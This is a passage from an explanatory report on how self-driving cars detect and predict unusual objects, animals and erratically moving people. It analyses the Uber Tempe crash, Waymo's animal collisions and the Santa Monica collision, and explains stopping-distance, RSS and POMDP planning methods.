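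CODA, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, comes closer to ordinary driving data. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. The software has to draw boxes around these objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8%, so they missed most of the objects or drew poorly fitting boxes. A detector designed for unknown objects could not identify them reliably either. Detectors have improved since 2022, so these figures are a better guide to how hard the task is than to what a current robotaxi can do.

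All three benchmarks mainly score single camera images. This makes the task too hard, because a robotaxi gets many views of the same object and may also have lidar. But the designers also chose images that contain something strange, which makes the task too easy, because a car spends nearly all its time among ordinary objects.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one object in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel objects and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million objects, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary objects. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are correct.

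If a car tracks 100 objects per mile, it will meet a novel one, unlike anything it was trained to recognise, about every 100 miles and have about 100 false alarms in that distance. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be unbearable to ride in and dangerous to follow. To make even half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% without missing more of the novel objects.

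A car can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before it reacts. However, errors in successive frames are not independent, since an oddly shaped bush looks odd in every frame. If they were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million and still catch about 86% of novel objects. Waiting for two extra frames at ten frames a second also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels about 4 metres.

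A better fix is to combine the novelty score with other information. The planner can ignore a strange object on a balcony and respond only to solid things in or near the car's path. It can also ease off the accelerator when an alarm is doubtful and brake hard only when a collision is likely, so false alarms do much less harm. This requires a good estimate of whether the object will enter the car's path, which Uber's test car lacked in Tempe, Arizona.

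### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the timeline below.

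| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
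| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's lidar, radar and cameras worked, and the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact. However, investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much better than the video suggests.

The trouble began with the labels, because the software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, but she was crossing it.

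Uber's "other" label was an example of the generic unknown object. It didn't help, because the software confidently predicted that anything with that label would stay still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The constant relabelling was a strong sign that the classifier could not identify the object, and a system could have slowed down in response.

The design also did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, though people do so every day. The NTSB gave this omission as the reason the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The right label would have helped only partly, because the software assumed a goal only for pedestrians near a crosswalk. For others, it could predict a crossing only from their observed speed, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

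Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for the next second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the system time to check the hazard and work out another path, or the human operator time to take over, but the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

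After that second, the software would brake hard only if braking at no more than 7 metres per second squared could still avoid the collision completely. That was not possible, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had chosen not to use maximum braking just to make a collision less severe, which is the opposite of the collision rule in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks.

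If the software had predicted Herzberg's path better, the emergency rules would not have mattered. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's braking limits.

Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies. From 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one person less than five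 months before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Other factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

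Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

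After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It reported that the new software, run on the sensor data from the crash, would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers had studied closely. The company also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Lower speeds leave more time to check a doubtful object, so it is unclear whether false alarms would have increased at 45 mph.

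### Why odd combinations escape

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects could have missed what was unusual in Tempe, because a person, a bicycle and a road are all common in training data. The duck chase also consisted mostly of everyday things. The scores and benchmarks described above rate how unfamiliar each object or pixel looks, so they do not flag a scene whose parts all look familiar, even when those parts are related in a way that was absent from the prediction software's training data.

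A detector that scored combinations of objects and flagged every new one would flag almost every street. With 200 kinds of object, there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five different ones, before considering where they are or what they are doing. Most new combinations, such as a postal van beside a man with a cello, make no difference to how the car should drive.

The combinations that matter are those that make the car's predictions wrong. A system can check for these by comparing each object's current position with the one it predicted a second earlier. The predictions for Herzberg would have failed this check repeatedly if the software had kept a record of her earlier positions. Predictions for a wheelchair driving in figure eights would fail it too. But the check raises an alarm only after an object has moved unexpectedly, and it does not identify the cause.

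## How does a car judge what an animal or an oddly behaving person will do?

A car that slows only after a wheelchair turns unexpectedly may slow too late. To react earlier, it needs predictions that allow for unusual movement.

### From past movement to possible paths

Prediction software typically takes in a road user's label, speed, direction, size and recent positions, along with the lanes and crosswalks on the map and the same data on everyone nearby. It then gives each possible path a probability. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the probabilities might be 70% for staying on the pavement, 25% for using the crosswalk and 5% for cutting across diagonally.

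Chai and colleagues at Waymo described one way to do this in *MultiPath* (2019). They grouped the paths in their training data by shape and kept one typical path, called an anchor, from each group. For a new road user, a neural network gives each anchor a probability and shifts it to fit the scene. The chance of finding the road user near position s at a given moment is then

p(s) = π₁N₁(s) + π₂N₂(s) + … + πₙNₙ(s)

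Here πₖ is the probability of anchor k, and Nₖ is a bell curve centred on the point the shifted anchor has reached by that moment. Like a classifier's probabilities, the π values always add up to 1, even if no anchor resembles what the person is about to do. Anchors from ordinary pedestrians will include standing still, walking straight and turning a corner, but probably not walking in a figure eight.

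A short history of movement makes this worse. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger and colleagues published in 2021, a model gets about one second of past movement and has to predict the next eight. Suppose the woman chasing the duck drove in a figure eight at 1.5 metres per second, and each loop had a radius of 2 metres. She would take about 17 seconds to complete it, so one second of history would show only a short curve.

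A prediction that she would continue straight would be about 2.1 metres off after two seconds. Predicting that she would keep turning at the same rate would work well until she crossed into the other loop. At that point the two-second prediction would be off by about 3.7 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

Including the duck in the prediction would help. Suppose the duck is equally likely to go left or right, and the woman follows it nine times in ten. Software that predicts them separately gives each a 50% chance of going left, so it expects them to go to opposite sides half the time. Software that predicts them together expects them to go to the same side 90% of the time, leaving the other side clear. Ettinger and colleagues included a task of predicting pairs of road users together, but their categories were vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with no animals.

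A costume can make it harder for a car's software to recognize a person, even before it predicts what the person will do. Waymo wrote in 2022 about estimating the positions of people's joints, which helps its software work out what they are doing. An inflatable dinosaur suit hides most joints. If the software labels the wearer an unknown object, it may predict that the wearer will stay still, as Uber's software did with its "other" label in Tempe.

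### Kangaroos and a backward wheelchair

The way an animal moves can also cause errors in the measurements a car uses to predict what the animal will do. In June 2017 David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that kangaroos were causing errors in the company's system for detecting large animals, which its engineers had developed with moose in Sweden. The system used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed further away than it was, then closer when it landed.

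Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo is 20 metres away. While the kangaroo is on the ground, its feet are 1.4 metres below the camera. At the top of a 0.7-metre hop, they are 0.7 metres below it and line up with a point on the road 40 metres away. A distance estimate based on that point doubles in about 0.4 seconds. Prediction software that used this estimate without correction would calculate that the kangaroo was moving away at more than 100 mph.

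Volvo's engineers had already filmed kangaroos near Canberra to improve the system, and Pickett said the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia. Volvo does not appear to have published results showing that it solved the problem. Lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly, but the software still has to predict where the kangaroo will land.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, says she tested several models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections, using a recording of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. All the models chose to drive on, which would have hit the friend. The developers then trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus repeated the test, she says, the models made the same choice with greater confidence.

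Her report comes without published data that others could check, but the effect is plausible. If all n wheelchairs in a model's training data moved the way they faced, a simple estimate of the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That estimate is 92% after 10 wheelchairs and 99.9% after 1,000, so more examples of the usual pattern make the exception seem less likely. Developers would need to include examples of people who move differently, or give measured movement more weight than the direction a chair faces.

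### The death of KitKat

Sometimes the car can no longer detect the animal. At about 11:40 pm on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo ran over KitKat, a cat who lived at Randa's Market on 16th Street in San Francisco. Three days later, Waymo said that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). Two witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds.

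Footage from the market's security camera became public in December. According to Mission Local, KitKat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) identified the woman in the footage as Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat at a nearby bar 20 minutes earlier. She crouched at the front of the car and tried to lure him out, but he retreated further underneath. Seconds after she stepped back, the car pulled out and a rear tyre hit him.

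Waymo's crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, fits the footage much better than the company's first statement did. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) doesn't name KitKat, but the time, city and details match. Waymo wrote that the cat sat partly under the car's front right corner while passengers were boarding, and moved further under when a pedestrian reached for it. The car then left at 5 mph.

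SFist, a local news site, called Waymo's first statement true because the cat did run under the car before it drove off. But that defence ignores that the cat was there for about 25 seconds. A cat that darts under a moving car gives the software almost no time to respond. Waymo said it left Brigman out because it didn't want to suggest that she was to blame. That is a considerate reason, but it doesn't explain why the statement said "as it was pulling away".

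### Remembering what the sensors have lost

Missy Cummings, who heads the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence". In her view, a car immediately loses track of anything that goes underneath it, because autonomous vehicles "don't have a memory".

Psychologists use the term "object permanence" for a child's understanding that a toy still exists after someone hides it. For a driving system, it can be defined as a probability that a hidden object is still there, which the software revises as time passes and evidence comes in.

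Suppose KitKat had a 50% chance of leaving while he was hidden, and the car's sensors would detect a departure 90% of the time. There are three possibilities: he stays (50%), he leaves and the sensors detect it (45%), or he leaves undetected (5%). If the sensors detect no departure, only the first and last remain, so the chance that he is still there is 50/(50 + 5), or about 91%.

This calculation doesn't require a sensor under the car. Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, confirmed to The New York Times that the cars have none there, but said Waymo designs them to have no blind spots around the vehicle. Good coverage around the car's edges makes it unlikely that a cat would leave undetected. The probability that the cat is still there should nevertheless fall with time. If the car detected no departure after a wait so long that 99 cats in 100 would have left, there would be only a 9% chance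 that the cat was still there.

Cummings's statement is too broad if she meant it literally. Tracking software commonly keeps a record of an object for a while after the sensors lose it. DeepSORT, a widely used tracker from Wojke and colleagues (2017), keeps the record for 30 frames, or 3 seconds at ten frames per second. In *Immortal Tracker* (2021), Wang and colleagues never deleted a record and kept predicting where each hidden object would be. They found on Waymo's public data that deleting records too early was the main reason trackers mistook a returning object for a new one. In *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (2021), Tokmakov and colleagues used simulated video to train a network to locate completely hidden objects.

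However, this research doesn't establish what Waymo's car did. It mostly concerns people and vehicles that pass behind something and reappear, not an animal that stops under the car itself. A tracker with a 3-second limit would have lost KitKat if he had been fully hidden for most of the 25 seconds. But Waymo reported that he was only partly under the corner at first, so he may have been fully hidden for just the last few seconds. The car may then still have had a record of him, which the planning software may have ignored because he was not on the path ahead. Waymo's public statements don't settle this. Cummings could be right that no memory of the cat affected this car's decision to leave, even if the broader claim about the technology is wrong.

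### What a crouching stranger implies

Brigman's behavior was another source of evidence for the car. Barna said that the car pulled away once the pedestrian moved out of its path. The software seems to have treated her as something to avoid, and the car did avoid her, although she told The New York Times that it was disorienting to have it pull away so close to her. To protect KitKat, the software would have had to infer why she was crouching there.

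A person's odd behaviour is evidence about things the car can't detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal is under the car at 1 pickup in 10,000. A passer-by crouches and reaches under the front of the car at half of those pickups, and at 1 in 10,000 of the others, perhaps to retrieve dropped keys. In 100 million pickups, 10,000 would have an animal under the car, and someone would reach under it at 5,000 of those. Someone would also reach under the car at about 10,000 of the pickups without an animal. So when a passer-by reaches under the car, the chance that an animal is there rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3, even if the car never detected the animal.

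Brigman's stepping back should not have lowered that chance much. If she had solved the problem, the cameras would probably have recorded a cat running off or something in her hands.

Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law who studies automotive technology, told the newspaper that Waymo's cars are good at predicting physical actions and can interpret a police officer's hand signals. But he thought this car probably could not recognise that someone crouching in front of it and looking underneath might signal a problem. He was judging from outside the company, but the car's behaviour is consistent with his view. Developers can train a car to interpret traffic hand signals because they have a limited set of meanings, but a stranger might crouch by a wheel for many different reasons. Some developers hope models that reason in words will handle such cases better.

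The same kind of inference applies to the duck. If the wheelchair had hidden the duck from the car's sensors, the woman's loops and her broom would still have suggested that she was chasing something.

### Would a human driver have stopped?

Cummings thought a driver would probably have seen KitKat go under the car and understood that he was still there. Several commenters on Mission Local's article disagreed, and one pointed out that the spot where he went under can't be seen from the driver's seat. This is a good objection, because the driver sits on the left, KitKat was at the front right corner, it was nearly midnight, and the bonnet hides the ground just ahead. The Waymo may have had a better view. The company's report describes the cat approaching from the sidewalk, so the car's cameras probably recorded him, but this doesn't prove that the software detected him at the time.

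A human driver would have been more likely to notice Brigman. She believes a human would have stopped to ask if everything was OK, and she could have spoken to a driver. The only official way for a bystander to report a problem with a Waymo was to scan a QR code on the car for a page of contact details, which was no help to someone with only a few seconds to act. But a human driver might also have left. One Mission Local reader wrote that he would drive away from a stranger yelling at his car. A human driver would probably have missed the cat but noticed Brigman, and that might have been enough to save the cat.

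Brigman, who supports Waymo, wants sensors under its cars and a way for people outside to communicate with them. The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* calls for a law requiring autonomous vehicles to protect cats and other small animals, and argues that the technology already exists.

### Counting animal collisions

Waymo's cars have also killed dogs. On 21 May 2023, one hit a small dog in San Francisco at about 23 mph while driving itself with a safety driver aboard. Guzman (2023) reports in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* that the dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and that Waymo said its system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. Waymo then simulated the crash using its own model of an always-attentive driver, and concluded that this driver could not have avoided the dog either.

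On 30 November 2025, a month after KitKat's death, another Waymo hit a small unleashed dog in the same city. Slashdot's *Waymo Hits a Dog In San Francisco, Reigniting Safety Debate* (2025) quotes a passenger who wrote on Reddit that they were not sure a human would have avoided the dog, but that a human would have responded differently to a bump and a car full of screaming people. Barna confirmed that the dog had died. The Swedish article *Koppla husdjuren*, from Dagens PS, adds that the dog had severe hip injuries and that its owners had it put down because they could not afford the treatment.

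The San Francisco Chronicle counted at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo cars since mid-2021 in NHTSA's data as of early December 2025, according to Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*. Five of them killed the animal. Platform Aeronaut has copies of at least four reports on later collisions, including one that Waymo filed in July 2026, which brings the total to at least 18. The Daily Mail counted nine crashes between July 2025 and July 2026, but these overlap with the others and can't be added to the total.

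These figures are too weak to show that Waymo's cars hit animals less often than human drivers do. Waymo reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so 18 collisions would be about one per 15 million miles. Newswav quotes an estimate that human drivers hit 5.4 million cats a year. If that figure is for the United States, where people drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, drivers hit one cat about every 600,000 miles, which is about 25 times Waymo's collision rate.

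One problem is that people seldom report running over a cat, so the human figure is an estimate, whereas Waymo's is a count of legally required reports. Even for crashes in general, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites research that drivers left more than half of US crashes in 2019 unreported to police. Waymo's count is also incomplete, since it leaves out any animal too small for the company to notice the impact. NHTSA also raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025, and running over a kitten may not cause enough damage to require a report.

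Raw totals can also be too high. NHTSA warns that one crash can produce several reports and that the number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric". A copy from Platform Aeronaut shows that Transdev, a contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, filed its own report on the dog killed in May 2023. Teoh and colleagues removed such repeats from NHTSA's robotaxi data for 2021 to 2024, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.

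The miles differ too, since national figures include country roads at dusk and in winter, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities with mild weather. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gave the same warning about robotaxi crash data as a whole. Teoh and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways and judging which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower. This is good evidence about crashes in general, but such a comparison would miss most collisions with cats. A fair test for animals would need cameras on human-driven cars covering the same streets at the same hours.

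### What happened in the individual cases

The reports are more useful for working out what went wrong. The table gives eight of the collisions, as Waymo described them.

| Date and place | Speed | Waymo's account | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023, San Francisco | 23 mph | A small dog ran out from behind a parked vehicle | Guzman |
| June 2024, Phoenix area | 35 mph | An apparent cat ran in front of the car, and the rear of the car hit it | Platform Aeronaut |
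| October 2024, San Francisco | 31 mph | A small dog was lying in the road, apparently after another vehicle had hit it | Platform Aeronaut |
| March 2025, Los Angeles | 18 mph | A domestic animal came out of a gap between parked cars | Platform Aeronaut |
| September 2025, Austin | 26 mph | A domestic animal came out from behind a parked vehicle | Platform Aeronaut |
| January 2026, Del Valle, Texas | 49 mph | A raccoon ran in from the left, and the car slowed | Platform Aeronaut |
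| May 2026, Burlingame, California | 48 mph | A deer ran in from the right | Platform Aeronaut |
| May 2026, Los Angeles | 28 mph | A domestic animal ran in from the kerb, and the car slowed | Platform Aeronaut |

In both the Phoenix case and KitKat's, the front of the car passed the animal and the rear hit it. A planner that checks only the path in front of the bumper could fail to predict either collision. The dog was lying still in the road, so predicting its movement was not the difficulty.

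In spring 2026, an Avride self-driving car ran over a mother duck near a park lake in Austin, according to Landymore (2026) in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*. A resident said that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed* adds that Avride confirmed the car was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel, and that the company replayed the scene several times in simulation. Avride also stopped using some streets around the lake, which protects the ducks there but doesn't improve the car's predictions elsewhere.

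In three of the eight Waymo cases, the animal came from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo wrote in 2015, when it was still Google's project, that its car would slow down if a deer appeared to be moving into the road. That rule works only when the sensors can detect the animal before it enters the road. If an animal is behind a row of parked cars, the self-driving car may have no past movement to predict from and can only allow for the possibility that something is there.

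## How fast should a car go when it cannot predict what happens next?

A driving system can't predict the path of a child or dog it hasn't detected yet, but it can choose its speed, which determines how much road the car will need to stop if one runs out.

### Stopping distance

A car keeps its full speed while the system reacts, then slows to a halt. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is

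d = vt + v²/(2a)

The second part follows because a car that brakes steadily takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed over that time. Doubling the speed doubles the first part and quadruples the second. Solving for v gives the highest speed that still allows a stop within d:

v = a[√(t² + 2d/a) − t]

Suppose a dog appears 10 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car can stop in time from speeds up to about 36 km/h (22 mph). With a reaction time of 1 second, that limit falls to about 24 km/h (15 mph). The table gives the speed at which the car would hit the dog at other initial speeds.

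| Initial speed | Impact speed with a 0.3-second reaction | Impact speed with a 1-second reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | Stops in time | 24 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 38 km/h | 50 km/h |

With the faster reaction, a car travelling at 40 km/h is only 4 km/h too fast to stop in time, but it hits the dog at 20 km/h because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

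Human drivers have very little time to brake when something blocks their view. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes 80 simulated collisions between vehicles that had been hidden from each other, nearly all involving a left turn. On average, the vehicles collided 1.65 seconds after coming into view. Human drivers take an average of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to respond, which leaves 0.15 to 0.35 seconds for braking. Braking at 7 m/s² for that long reduces speed by only 4 to 9 km/h. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds could reduce it by 34 km/h.

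Even a car that reacts quickly cannot always avoid a collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting sudden hazards into recorded drives. When the hazard was half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% of cases in one set of recordings and 28% in the other. With more than half a second of warning, braking could prevent every collision.

The formula doesn't give the distance at which something might appear. A child could step out from a row of parked cars 2 metres ahead, and a car with a 0.3-second reaction would have to be driving at no more than 13 km/h to stop in time. Few people would accept that speed on every street with parked cars, so developers need a way to decide which events a car must be ready for.

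### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The law asks drivers to take reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to turn that duty into mathematics. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It sets a minimum distance between a car and the car in front:

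d = vᵣρ + ½αρ² + (vᵣ + αρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to α during that time, then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero and the last term disappears. A car travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², needs

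5.5 + 0.25 + 12²/8 = 23.75 metres

The ordinary stopping formula gives 20.6 metres with the same response time and braking. RSS adds about 3 metres because the car might be speeding up when the obstacle appears. If the developer could count on braking at 7 m/s², the RSS distance would fall to 16 metres.

When the gap is smaller than d, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to check a version of this proof for movement along a lane.

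The proof therefore depends on other people staying within limits that somebody has chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this was unavoidable. If B were infinite, drivers would have to treat every moving car ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow normally. A car surrounded by others on a motorway also cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. The researchers wanted regulators to help set the limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

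RSS also covers pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person standing on a residential street, who could set off in any direction. If she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, she moves 50 centimetres, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. With the same settings, the radius for a wheelchair already moving at 1.5 m/s would be about 2.6 metres.

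The woman chasing the duck might break these assumptions. The 2.6 metres are enough only if she notices the car and brakes, but she may be watching the duck. A car doing 11 m/s with the settings above could take 3.5 seconds to stop, and in that time she could travel more than 5 metres, which is wider than a lane. If she turns or keeps going instead of stopping as assumed, the proof no longer applies. If they then collided, RSS would show at most that the car was not at fault.

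Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no car can avoid every accident. They aim for a car that never causes one and require it to make up for other people's mistakes when it can do so without causing another crash. A developer could also widen the limits for someone moving erratically, but the system would first have to recognise the erratic movement.

### Capping the chance of a collision

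RSS assumes fixed limits on what people do. A planner can instead use the prediction software's probabilities and rule out only paths whose collision probability exceeds a cap, like the thresholds in the earlier example with four ranked rules.

The cap can fail because the planner compares it with an estimated risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the cap is 1 in 1,000 and the software estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance that the wheelchair will turn into the car's path. That estimate may be accurate for wheelchairs crossing a street, but the true chance for someone in a wheelchair chasing a duck could be 1 in 5. Lowering the cap to 1 in 5,000 would make the car more cautious around ordinary pedestrians but wouldn't change its behavior here, because the wrong estimate would still be below the cap.

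A developer can allow for this by mixing in some doubt. If w is the chance that the prediction is worthless, p₁ the predicted chance of a collision and p₂ the chance for someone who might do anything, then the planner can use

p = (1 − w)p₁ + wp₂

If p₁ is 1 in 10,000 and p₂ is 1 in 5, a w of just 1% raises p to about 1 in 480, and the car waits. But w has to come from something like the novelty scores described earlier, so each false alarm would now make the car wait needlessly.

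Prediction software can also be too optimistic because its training data contain so few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested driving world models, which generate video of how a scene might continue. People watched clips the models generated from 100 scenes and noted whether each showed a collision. They sorted the rest by what prevented one, and one category was for clips in which a road user vanished. A planner that counted such a clip as a safe outcome would underestimate the risk.

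### Planning for everything a person could do

A planner can avoid relying on probabilities by allowing for every position a road user could physically reach. This protects the woman whichever way she turns, but it can make driving impossible, as a short calculation shows.

Let T be the time a pedestrian needs to reach the car's path. When she sets off, the car must be either far enough away to stop or close enough to get past before she arrives. It always has one of these options if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in time T:

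vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vT, so v ≤ 2a(T − t)

If a car had to allow for anyone instantly breaking into a 5 m/s run, a person standing 2 metres from its path could reach it in 0.4 seconds. Counting only collisions with the front of the car, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s² would limit its speed to no more than 5 km/h. If the person stood 1.5 metres away, the car could not move at all, so one person waiting at a kerb could keep it stopped indefinitely.

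People can't reach full speed instantly. If they accelerate at 2 m/s², as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, the person 2 metres away needs 1.4 seconds to cover that distance, and the car may do 56 km/h. The researchers also cite an estimated acceleration of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt, which would lower the limit to 42 km/h. Planning for "everything" therefore still requires an assumption about what people can do, and the permitted speed depends heavily on it.

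### Keeping several continuations open

Contingency planning takes into account that the car will soon have more information. The planner prepares a separate plan for each likely future, but all the plans must begin with the same action because the car can't yet determine which future will occur.

Suppose the car is 15 metres from the woman at 36 km/h and will know within a second whether she is turning into its lane. If it holds its speed for that second, it will be 5 metres away and need about 10 metres to stop. If it immediately brakes at 3 m/s², it will be 6.5 metres away at 25 km/h and need 5.6 metres to stop. It can then stop if she turns in and speed up again if she turns away. A planner that considered only the most likely future might hold its speed, and one that considered only the worst would brake to a halt straight away.

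The method works only for futures that the planner includes. For example, the duck might double back and the woman might follow it in a direction the planner did not include. Requiring the car to always be able to stop in its lane covers some of these cases.

### When it pays to wait and watch

Engineers can also account for the value of information by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of choices in which some important fact is hidden, such as whether the woman has given up the chase. The software keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it with every observation. It then chooses the action with the best expected outcome, including the benefit of anything it would learn.

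Suppose there is a 40% chance that a woman ahead of the car is still chasing a duck. If she is, passing her carries a 1-in-5,000 risk of hitting her, and if she isn't, it carries none. The developer treats a collision as equivalent to a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days. The expected harm of passing now is therefore 0.4 × 1,000,000/5,000, or 80 seconds of delay. Waiting until there is no doubt takes 30 seconds, so waiting is better.

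The car could also watch for 3 seconds and then decide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she looks calm if she has given up, and a 10% chance if she hasn't. The car passes if she looks calm and otherwise waits the full 30 seconds. The 4% chance that she looks calm but is still chasing adds 0.04 × 200, or 8 seconds. The 42% chance that she doesn't look calm adds 0.42 × 30, or 12.6 seconds. With the 3 seconds of watching, the total is 23.6 seconds, so watching first is the best option.

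If she looked the same in both cases, those 3 seconds would be wasted. If the developer set the penalty for a collision ten times higher, one calm observation would not be enough, and the car should watch for another 3 seconds before passing. The advice in Waymo's 2015 post to slow down or stop until more information is available follows roughly the same reasoning. Sometimes the car has to move to get more information, for example by creeping forward until its sensors can detect what is behind a van.

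These calculations grow quickly. With three possible actions and four possible observations at each step, ten steps produce about 62 billion sequences, so practical planners examine only a sample. A POMDP also needs a model of how people look when they have given up a chase. If the developers have no data on this, the software's estimate of what it can learn by waiting may be as wrong as its predictions.

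### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed account, which is preliminary. At about 8:30 am, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned, empty, into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front.

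Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the car hit her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to what Waymo describes as its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

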